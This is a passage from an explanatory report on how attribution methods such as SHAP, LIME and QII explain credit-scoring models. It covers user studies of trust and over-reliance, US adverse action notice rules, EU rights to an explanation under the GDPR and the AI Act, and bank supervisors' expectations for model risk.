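| Kept a correct first decision despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

A fifth group, whose chat also commented on the reasons behind their first decisions, had similar results to the dashboard group. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and the increase in following wrong advice is called over-reliance. The drop in the last row was significant for every group with explanations, while the rise in the row above was significant only for the scripted chat. Each participant saw at most three cases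 with wrong advice, so the figures are weak evidence about any one person, but the pattern across groups is clear.

People working with the AI also did worse than the AI alone. Participants averaged 64.5 per cent across all groups and would have reached 70 per cent by always following its advice, so relying on it more was sensible in that narrow sense. But a lender that employs a reviewer to catch the model's mistakes gains nothing if explanations persuade the reviewer to accept those mistakes.

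He and colleagues suspect that the explanations made people think they understood the system better than they did. The results for the GPT-4 chat fit this idea. The inputs its users considered most important matched the SHAP ranking less well than those of the other groups with explanations, yet these users agreed with the AI just as often.

Because participants could see five kinds of explanation, the experiment doesn't show how much SHAP contributed. To isolate its effect, an experiment would have to give one group advice alone and another group the same advice with only Shapley values. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) uses a design like this for loan decisions and adds groups for rules, similar cases and counterfactuals.

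These participants were also not loan officers, who have experience and are accountable for their decisions, and no applicant's money was at stake. Experience might make reviewers harder to persuade, but the studies of data scientists suggest that professional training is not enough protection. None of these experiments tested clinicians or people who wanted to understand a real decision they had received.

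### Trusting the model more

More trust is a benefit only if the model is trustworthy. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied trust in a loan model that favoured men, approving 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women in test data. Across a series of surveys, 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, each saw seven applications with explanations. Two of these, one from a man and one from a woman, differed only in the applicant's sex but received different recommendations.

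In a set of surveys comparing six displays, people who saw LIME's bar chart scored highest on comprehension. They averaged 41.2 points, compared with 39.7 and 38.7 for two SHAP charts and 23.0 for a display of if-then rules. The surveys tested LIME's chart, not its algorithm, because the researchers gave every display the same order of inputs and the same contributions, taken from SHAP by default. The comprehension questions covered the model's decision, the most important input and the inputs that pushed towards each answer. LIME's chart shows most of this directly, so a high score means that people could read the chart, but not that they could predict the model's output for another applicant.

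People who understood the model better tended to trust it slightly less, with a correlation of −0.28. The relationship disappeared when Kaufman and colleagues accounted for how biased people thought the model was. In another experiment, they replaced the model with one that approved men and women at similar rates, and trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Both results suggest that a clear explanation can help people match their trust to a model's fairness.

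Trust also changed for worse reasons. When participants saw the same biased model in a more complicated display with extra graphs, they perceived less bias and trusted the model more, by 0.20 standard deviations, though their comprehension hardly changed. A lender could therefore make its model seem more trustworthy by complicating the explanation. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. The largest difference had little to do with the explanation, as trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants believed that the model would lend to them, or that it would be right not to.

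Explanations reduced trust in the wolf classifier, and clearer ones reduced trust in the biased loan model, but explanations increased reliance on wrong advice in the experiment by He and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that people can report little trust in a system and still follow it. A more important reason is probably that snow and sex are obviously bad reasons for a prediction, whereas a model can be wrong about a borrower for reasons that look good, such as a low income or a missed payment. The attribution then lists sensible inputs beside a wrong answer, with no sign that the answer is wrong. Making people decide before they see the advice doesn't solve this, because participants in He and colleagues' experiment had already done so, and those with explanations still gave up most of their correct decisions when the AI disagreed.

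## Explaining credit refusals under United States law

A lender in the United States that refuses an application must tell the applicant why, whether a person or a model made the decision. Two federal laws determine what the lender must disclose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974, forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or age, and since 1976 it has also required a statement of specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires lenders to disclose their use of credit reports and credit scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules under ECOA, called Regulation B, and publishes an official commentary on them.

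### What a notice must contain

Lenders must give an adverse action notice when they refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice can give the reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or its passing score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary, adds further conditions:

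- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must name the real factor even if the applicant may not see the connection with creditworthiness, as with the age of a car.
- There is no set number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short. A notice therefore contains much less information than an attribution, although the lender needs the signs and sizes of the attributions to choose the right factors to list.

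The FCRA requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, together with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the applicant's credit report. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision. Suppose a lender's model uses a credit score, income and debts, and a low income is the main reason for a refusal. The key factors behind the credit score might be late payments and high card balances, so a notice that listed only those would omit the main reason. Attributions for the lender's model can show that the credit score counted against the applicant but not what lowered it, so they do not supply the key factors that the FCRA requires.

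Many lenders decide in stages, and the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring model and an employee then refuses the loan, attributions for the model's score don't provide the reasons needed for the notice. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. Shapley values for the whole process can give that reason too little weight. Suppose a lender approves only people with a high income and no bankruptcy. For an applicant with a low income and a bankruptcy, the two inputs get equal shares, even if the lender refused the loan because of the bankruptcy without checking the income.

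A lender that has enough data to decide on an incomplete application cannot give the missing information as its reason for refusing. But some models treat an empty field as a sign of risk, and LIME or QII could correctly rank that field first. The lender would then have no reason to give that was both permitted and true, so it should probably not let its model use empty fields as a signal.

### The Bureau's circulars and their withdrawal

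The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that ECOA's notice requirements apply even to models so complex that lenders struggle to identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and it cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defense.

The Bureau drew two purposes for the notices from court decisions and a Senate report on the 1976 law. Lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions, and applicants who know the reasons can try to improve their credit or correct a mistake.

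In a footnote on methods such as LIME, the Bureau wrote that after-the-fact explanations "approximate models" and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". This description fits LIME's surrogate better than QII's averages, whose only error comes from sampling. But even an exact average can be wrong for a notice if it is based on an unsuitable comparison.

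Circular 2023-03 concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. Under the appendix containing the forms, a lender whose model used a factor not on the checklist cannot just tick the nearest item and should add the true reason to the list.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. It gave general reasons, such as reducing compliance burdens and cutting back its own enforcement, and raised no specific objection to either circular.

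The withdrawal has a limited effect because circular 2022-03 mostly repeats Regulation B and its commentary. The Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026 but left the adverse action rules untouched, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the amendments. The explicit warning about approximate explanations is gone, but reasons must still be accurate, and a court could draw the same conclusion from that requirement. The Bureau itself is now less likely to enforce the rules, but the states and other federal agencies also enforce them.

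### From attributions to reasons

A lender that bases its notices on attributions has to take roughly these steps:

1. Identify the stage that led to the refusal, and choose the output to explain.
2. Choose the applicants to compare with and the way to replace inputs.
3. Calculate an attribution for each input.
4. Keep the inputs that lowered the score, or raised the predicted risk.
5. Group inputs that describe the same thing.
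6. Rank the groups and select the principal ones.
7. Translate each into a specific reason.

At the second step, independent replacement fits better with the rule that reasons must relate to factors actually scored. With conditional replacement, or with LIME fitted to real applicants, the notice could include a factor that the model ignored, such as the renter's home or the missing premium card in the earlier examples.

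The fourth step depends on the sign of each feature's attribution, and LIME's use of ranges can reverse that sign. For the earlier applicant with an income of 31,000, a notice based on LIME would leave income out, while one based on Shapley values could include it.

Grouping can change which reason comes first. Suppose an additive score produces these attributions:

| Input | Attribution | Group |
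|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −10 | payment history |
| Card balances | −6 | card use |
| Number of cards | −5 | card use |
| Share of card limit used | −4 | card use |

Late payments rank first among single inputs, but card use ranks higher once the lender adds up its three inputs, which total −15. Grouping can also hide a reason. If the number of cards had an attribution of +8 instead, card use would total only −2 and might drop out of the notice, even though the high balances counted against the applicant. When inputs interact, merging them before the calculation, rather than adding their attributions afterwards, can change their combined Shapley value.

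Random sampling matters most when choosing between the last reason listed and the first one left out. Suppose a notice lists four reasons, the fourth and fifth inputs have true shares of −0.030 and −0.026, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.005. The estimates rank these two inputs in the wrong order in about 29 per cent of runs, so two identical applicants could receive different notices. With 25 times as many samples, the standard error falls to 0.001 and the order is wrong in about 0.2 per cent of runs.

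Some inputs can also be hard to put into words. The change in a ratio of two balances over six months, for example, has no everyday name, and the lender is not allowed to substitute a more familiar reason that the model didn't use.

### One scorecard, two leading reasons

The commentary describes two methods that lenders can use to select the reasons. Both choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

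Suppose a lender adds up points for income, credit history and card use, and the passing score is 105. An applicant has 60 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just above passing | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| History | 10 | 30 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| Card use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 110 | 50 | 110 | 50 |

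Card use is the most important reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but the least important when the applicant is compared with those who only just passed. The applicant, the scorecard and the total shortfall are the same in both comparisons.

These shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. If sⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points for factor j, replacing that factor changes the total by the same amount whatever else the analyst has already replaced. Its marginal influence is therefore identical in every order, and

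φⱼ = sⱼ(xⱼ) − average of sⱼ over the reference applicants

The Banzhaf value and the single-input version of QII give the same result, so the two methods in the commentary are effectively the same attribution method with different reference distributions.

LIME with its default settings resembles the comparison with all applicants. If the points for each factor depend on four ranges that each contain a quarter of the applicants, and LIME uses the same ranges, its coefficients are −6.7 for income, −26.7 for history and −33.3 for card use, each 4/3 of the Shapley value. The resemblance holds only if LIME's training data represent all applicants. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the data may leave out everyone it refused. LIME would then compare the applicant with past borrowers, which matches neither method in the commentary.

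A notice that named all three factors would contain the same reasons under both comparisons. If the lender named only two, it would list card use and history under one comparison, and history and income under the other. With dozens of factors, the lists could still differ even if the lender gave four reasons. A factor can also count against the applicant under one comparison and in their favor under the other. With 35 points for card use, the applicant would be 10 points below the average of all applicants but 5 above the average of those who just passed.

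The second comparison seems to suit the educational purpose better, since it shows how the applicant differs from people who narrowly passed. Even so, the named reasons may not fully explain the refusal. If the lender names history and income and raises both to the averages of those who narrowly passed, the total is 45 + 35 + 20 = 100, still five points short. Rerunning the model this way is a simple check on any notice, and here it suggests that the lender should add card use as a third reason.

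A lender also has to decide whether to explain the score or the yes/no decision. If the reference is a single approved applicant with 45, 35 and 30 points, replacing any one or two of the refused applicant's factors brings the total to at most 100, so approval requires replacing all three. Each factor then has a Shapley value of −1/3 for the decision, and none stands out as the principal reason. History still ranks first for the score, so explaining the score is more useful for a notice.

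A boosted-tree model has no separate points for each factor, so the commentary's comparisons do not apply to it directly. Shapley values can replace the missing shortfalls, but it is unclear how closely the resulting reasons must match to count as "substantially similar". The choice of reference matters for such models too, as Sudjianto and Burakov showed with simulated applicants. Since both comparisons are acceptable, a lender could calculate both and send whichever reasons it preferred. Choosing and recording the reference before any applications arrive would prevent this.

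### Testing the tools on credit models

FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluates the fidelity and consistency of explanation tools for lending. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to build a range of underwriting models, including logistic regression and boosted trees. According to FinRegLab, the team applied tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and three open-source tools (SHAP, LIME and permutation importance), then checked whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same question about the same model.

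A shorter paper from the project, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, focuses on whether the tools help to find a less discriminatory model. It uses three main measures:

- **Adverse impact ratio:** the protected group's approval rate divided by that of the comparison group. For the moving company that hired 20 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, it would be 0.33.
- **Standardized mean difference:** the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.
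- **AUC:** the chance that the model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted.

The AUC is necessary because a lender could achieve a perfect adverse impact ratio by approving people at random, which would give an AUC of only 0.5.

FinRegLab cautiously concluded that tools for managing explainability and fairness "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use. An outside team's tests of competing products on the same models are better evidence than a company's tests of its own product. But agreement between tools does not prove that a notice is correct, and holding promise is a low standard for tools used to write a notice that must accurately state why someone was refused. Since 2023 the Bureau has withdrawn guidance on this subject instead of adding to it.

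### Proxies under the amended rules

Until July 2026, Regulation B included the effects test, which lawyers call disparate impact. Under this test, a lending practice that was neutral on its face could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. The CFPB removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), arguing that the text of ECOA contains no language about effects. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria violate the Act only if they function as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

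QII measures how much an input affects the gap between groups. Under the effects test, if a lender's gap closed when an analyst replaced one input, as the moving company's did, the lender could have had to show a business need for that input. The lender could also have used the result to look for a less harmful alternative. Under the new rule, the same result is evidence that the input may serve as a proxy, but it doesn't show why the lender used it. With machine learning, there may have been no intention, because the training procedure set the input's weight to predict repayment. It is an open question whether a lender that finds a proxy in an audit and keeps it is then using it with intent.

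Applicants can learn little about proxies from the notices. An applicant who reads "length of residence" cannot tell whether that factor contributes to a racial gap, because detecting this requires data on many applicants.

The Bureau is unlikely to look for such gaps. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and concentrated on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Lenders still have reasons to measure gaps, because disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws. Lawyers writing for Mondaq advise lenders not to abandon the analysis.

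The amendments may not last, because two lawsuits challenge them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in a federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026. One of the plaintiffs, SolasAI, sells software for reducing bias in credit models, and FinRegLab tested its tool. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on 21 July, and the parties will file briefs until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

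If a court strikes the rule down, lenders may still escape liability for what they did while it was in force. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* points to a provision that protects anyone who followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later declares it invalid. The provision would not cover claims under other laws, so a lender that stopped looking for proxies in 2026 would still risk such claims over its mortgages.

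### Should lenders use simpler models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against explaining complex models after the fact in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasons that some explanations must be wrong, because a separate explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original model unnecessary. She adds that, for data with meaningful inputs, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones, so a lender may gain little by using a model that is harder to understand.

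The argument from mismatch applies to LIME, whose surrogate can have large errors near the case. It is weaker against exact Shapley values, which do not replace the model with a surrogate and can correctly summarize how the applicant's score differs from the reference applicants' scores. But a scorecard also avoids most of the other problems described here. The lender gets the reasons by subtraction, without random samples or impossible applicants, and an examiner can check them with a calculator.

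Using a simple model doesn't solve every problem, though. The scorecard in the points example is fully interpretable, but two acceptable comparisons still gave different leading reasons. People can also misread models that are simple by design. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, the static charts that lowered accuracy included charts of a generalized additive model, a close relative of the scorecard.

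Companies that sell tools for complex models reject the case for simple ones. Zest AI (2025) attributes the arguments for "so-called 'interpretable' models" to older firms trying to sway the industry. It also distinguishes its own methods from "post hoc" methods, which it considers problematic as well, and cites its own experiment as evidence that its explanations are accurate. Zest AI has a commercial interest in these claims, so an independent replication of the experiment would carry more weight.

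A better argument for complex models is that they can represent interactions. A large debt may be harmless for someone with a high and steady income, but a scorecard with separate points for debt and income deducts the same amount from everyone. A complex model that captures this could approve reliable borrowers whom the scorecard refuses, and for them an approval is worth more than a clear notice. A lender can check whether this happens often enough to justify the complex model by training both kinds of model on its own data and comparing their accuracy. It should also count how often the complex model's leading reasons change with the random seed, the grouping and the reference. Where the complex model predicts only slightly better, the scorecard seems the better choice, because an inaccurate notice harms the applicant and can put the lender in breach of ECOA.

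## European rights to an explanation and the supervision of bank models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a refused applicant to ask for an explanation of the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and expected consequences for them. The right applies at least to decisions covered by Article 22, which are those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the outcome.

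### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy a credit score from an agency and make the final decision themselves, so it was unclear which of the two owed the applicant an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2023), decided this in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans. A lender had refused a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the decisions.

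The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

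QII could measure how strongly a lender draws on a score, but the result depends on the quantity chosen. Suppose a bank decides on the score alone, approving the 95 per cent of applicants whose score is sufficient and refusing the rest. Replacing each applicant's score with that of a randomly chosen applicant changes the outcome for only 9.5 per cent of applicants on average, which makes the score look unimportant. For an applicant with an insufficient score, it changes the outcome 95 per cent of the time. The second number is closer to what the Court relied on.

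The ruling concerns a score that one company sends to another. It doesn't settle cases where a bank employee reviews the output of the bank's own model. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, people who saw explanations usually followed the AI, so a human reviewer may add little independent judgement.

### What the explanation has to contain

The leading judgment on the content of an explanation is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

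An Austrian court found this inadequate, and its decision became final, but the authority in charge of enforcing it thought the company had already done enough. CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed at least the following:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
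- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but the company can't refuse to explain a model because it is complex.

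The Court added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court allowed national courts to accept such a statement, but didn't require one in every case or rule out other forms.

### Testing the methods against that standard

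A description of a model, such as "equal weighting", does not explain an individual result. Suppose a linear model gives three factors the same slope, 1, and an applicant is 3 points below average on the first factor, average on the second and 1 point above average on the third. The applicant's Shapley values are −3, 0 and +1, although the weighting is equal. A QII report would therefore tell CK how much each input influenced her rating, which the company's statement did not. The Austrian court asked whether she was entitled to this information, but the CJEU did not specifically require it.

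An attribution still may not show what would have changed the result. The lender in the running example approves only applicants with both a high income and low debts. Another lender approves anyone who has at least one of the two. Both refuse the applicant with a low income and high debts:

| | Lender that requires both | Lender that requires either |
|---|---|---|
| LIME coefficients, income and debts | −0.417 each | −0.583 each |
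| QII Shapley values, income and debts | −0.125 each | −0.375 each |
| Result with a high income only | refused | approved |
| Result with low debts only | refused | approved |
| Result with both changed | approved | approved |

Both attribution methods rank the two inputs equally and give them negative signs at both lenders. An applicant who read either list could not tell whether one improvement would have been enough. The attributions differ in size between lenders, but the applicant would need to know a lot about the method to infer anything from that. The last three rows show directly whether one improvement would have been enough, and the lender can produce them with only three runs of the model.

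For numerical inputs, "the extent" of a variation suggests an amount. LIME's default coefficients compare whole ranges and QII's values are averages, so neither method gives that amount. If approval depends on income crossing a single threshold, the lender can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten runs of the model narrow an interval of 32,000 euros to about 31 euros.

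Statements of changed outcomes can omit important information, because the company has to select a few variations and could choose harmless ones. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs of inputs that could change together, each by varying amounts. If changing either CK's sex or her address would have reversed the result, for example, the company could truthfully report only the address and hide possible discrimination. The statement also doesn't show which other data counted for or against her. An attribution for every input shows this more fully.

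Neither kind of explanation reliably identifies all the data used. A short LIME list omits most inputs, and an input with a zero coefficient or Shapley value may still affect the model's output. The simplest remedy is for the company to list the inputs. It can then add the main attributions and a few examples of how different inputs would have changed the outcome, including any single change that would have reversed it. This seems closest to what the Court described.

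None of the three can establish that the applicant's data are correct, a check the CJEU places under the separate right to see one's own data. They also don't cover steps outside the model, such as the passing score or an employee's review, or justify the use of a factor. They can also describe the wrong profile. If the score CK received differed from the one the phone operator used, a perfect attribution for the first would not explain why the operator refused her. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain both how it had reached the result of the "actual" profiling and any difference between that result and the one it had given her.

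### Trade secrets and independent checks

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law as a rule excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU rejected this general exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

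This procedure could give an outsider the black-box access that LIME and QII require and that a refused applicant lacks. A court's expert could rerun the model without publishing its formula. A claim that different data would have changed the outcome is the easiest to check, since the expert only has to enter the altered data. To reproduce a LIME explanation, the expert also needs the settings and the random seed. To check a QII report, the expert needs the reference cases, which are usually records of other applicants. The privacy risk is greatest when the comparison is with one approved applicant, because the explanation itself might reveal that person's income or debts.

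### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. People can ask the organization that uses a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score as high-risk, but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

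Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It could therefore cover decisions that a bank employee makes on the basis of a model's recommendation. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so this will probably be its main use in lending. Attribution methods are less helpful for these decisions. LIME and QII can explain the model's score, but they can't practically measure how much the score influenced the employee, because the employee would have to decide thousands of altered versions of the application. The bank therefore also needs a record of the employee's reasons.

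The start date of this right is not entirely clear, but on a literal reading of the AI Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act applies in general from that date, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change it. The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

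Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because legislators could have expressly postponed Article 86 and did not. But the European Commission's page on the article, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives no application date. Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave August 2026 in a consumer manual, but the manual predates the amendments and so doesn't resolve the question. In the meantime, an applicant refused by a fully automated system can rely on the GDPR.

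### How much should an explanation enable a person to do?

Legal scholars disagreed about the GDPR right to an explanation long before the Court ruled. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people general information about how a system works, but no right to have a particular decision explained. The phrase "obtain an explanation" appears only in recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding by itself. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights. The 2025 judgment largely supports Selbst and Powles. The CJEU used recital 71 to interpret the binding text and reasoned that people cannot contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

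In 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, also proposed counterfactual explanations to help people without disclosing the model's internal workings. The Court's remark about varying the data resembles their proposal, although the Court rejected the narrower reading of the law that Wachter and Mittelstadt had defended.

The remaining disagreement is about what explanations are for. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organizations, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case should also govern Article 86. It wants explanations to help people recognize violations of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain to an authority. It cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued in 2019 that the underlying right determines what has to be transparent. For example, someone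 with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors went into the decision.

A LIME list or QII report on one decision cannot meet BEUC's demand, since recognizing a gap between groups takes data on many applicants. BEUC also overstates how similar the two laws are when it says they use the same wording. Article 86 concerns the system's role and the main elements of the decision, while the GDPR concerns the logic involved. A short list of principal reasons might satisfy Article 86 more easily than the GDPR.

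An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is more sceptical of Article 86. It welcomes the new right but expects its practical effect to be limited, because the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems with certain harmful effects. This seems correct for fully automated credit refusals, but Article 86 could matter more when an employee has a real part in the decision.

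### What supervisors ask of a bank

Bank supervisors are less concerned with whether one applicant understands a refusal than with whether the bank understands the model well enough to rely on it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out their expectations in 2011 in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. They defined model risk as the possible harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or that people misuse. Banks were expected to have qualified people who were independent of a model's developers challenge it critically, and to validate it in three ways:

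1. Check that its design and assumptions are sound.
2. Monitor whether it continues to work as intended.
3. Compare its outputs with what actually happened.

The 2011 guidance predates LIME and QII and sets no standard for approximate explanations, but its broad definition of a model covers quantitative methods that turn input data into estimates. LIME's surrogate arguably meets that definition, so a bank that relied on LIME would have to validate the surrogate as well as the credit model. QII doesn't fit a surrogate, but it also involves choices that a validator should test, such as the reference cases and the treatment of correlated inputs.

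Both methods can help with the first check. If they show that a high income lowered an applicant's score, for example, the validator can investigate whether the model has learned a real interaction or an error. The methods help much less with the third check, because an attribution describes the model's output whether or not the borrower later repays.

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, addressed explainability in *Managing Explanations* (2025), by Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and colleagues. They observe that many existing rules on model risk don't mention explainability, although requirements for documentation, validation and independent review imply it. Complex AI models would have difficulty meeting those requirements. They also warn that explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading, so a bank can't make a complex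 model acceptable just by adding one.

They propose that a supervisor could accept a less explainable model if it performs better, provided that the bank assesses the risks properly and adds safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the supervisor could limit their use to certain kinds of loan or set a floor on the resulting requirement.

A floor is a reasonable way to control a bank's overall risk, since it limits the damage even if nobody fully understands the model, but it doesn't help a refused applicant. Because the GDPR makes no exception for complex models, a bank could satisfy its supervisor and still fail to give the applicant a lawful explanation.

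### The Bank of England's test of QII

The closest test of QII from a supervisor's perspective is a 2019 Bank of England working paper, *Machine Learning Explainability in Finance*, by Philippe Bracke, Anupam Datta, Carsten Jung and Shayak Sen. They trained a boosted-tree model to predict defaults on UK mortgages, then estimated Shapley values by intervening on its inputs. They treated the model as a black box, as an outside supervisor might have to.

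The loan-to-value ratio, which compares a loan with the value of the home, and the current interest rate were among the most influential inputs. Economists already knew that both were related to mortgage default. This makes it less likely that the model relied on an obvious accident of the data, as the wolf classifier relied on snow, but it doesn't prove that every prediction had a sensible basis.

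The explanations also differed substantially between groups of loans because the model was non-linear, so Bracke and his co-authors grouped loans with similar explanations. In the running example, income and debts have the same average absolute Shapley value, 1/4, which hides the fact that the two middle rows have opposite explanations. Grouping would separate those rows, and a supervisor could then examine each group without reading thousands of individual reports.

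They also ran the model on simulated data that had not been used in training or testing. This matters to a supervisor because a model can behave well on past loans but badly when conditions change. Influences calculated on past loans would give little warning of that.

Lenders usually charge higher interest rates on loans with a high loan-to-value ratio, so the two leading inputs are correlated, and replacing one alone creates some unrealistic mortgages. The interest rate also partly reflects the lender's view of the borrower's risk, so its influence on the prediction doesn't show how many more borrowers would default if rates rose. Bracke and his co-authors acknowledge that their analysis leaves some uncertainty about the model.

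The study demonstrated a way to examine a model, using one built for research rather than a bank's lending system. Datta and Sen had also developed QII, and they co-founded TruEra, which sold software for explaining models. The agreement with earlier economic research is useful partly because it doesn't depend on their judgement of their own method.

### Documented use

Financial firms' use of Shapley-based explanations is better documented than their use of QII. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services*, a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that measures of feature importance and Shapley-based methods were the most common explanation techniques. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it.

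The survey is stronger evidence than a vendor's list of customers because the supervisors collected the answers themselves. It still relies on what firms reported, covers many uses besides credit, and doesn't show whether an explanation ever led a firm to correct or reject a model. Vendors' claims, such as Zest AI's, don't show this either.
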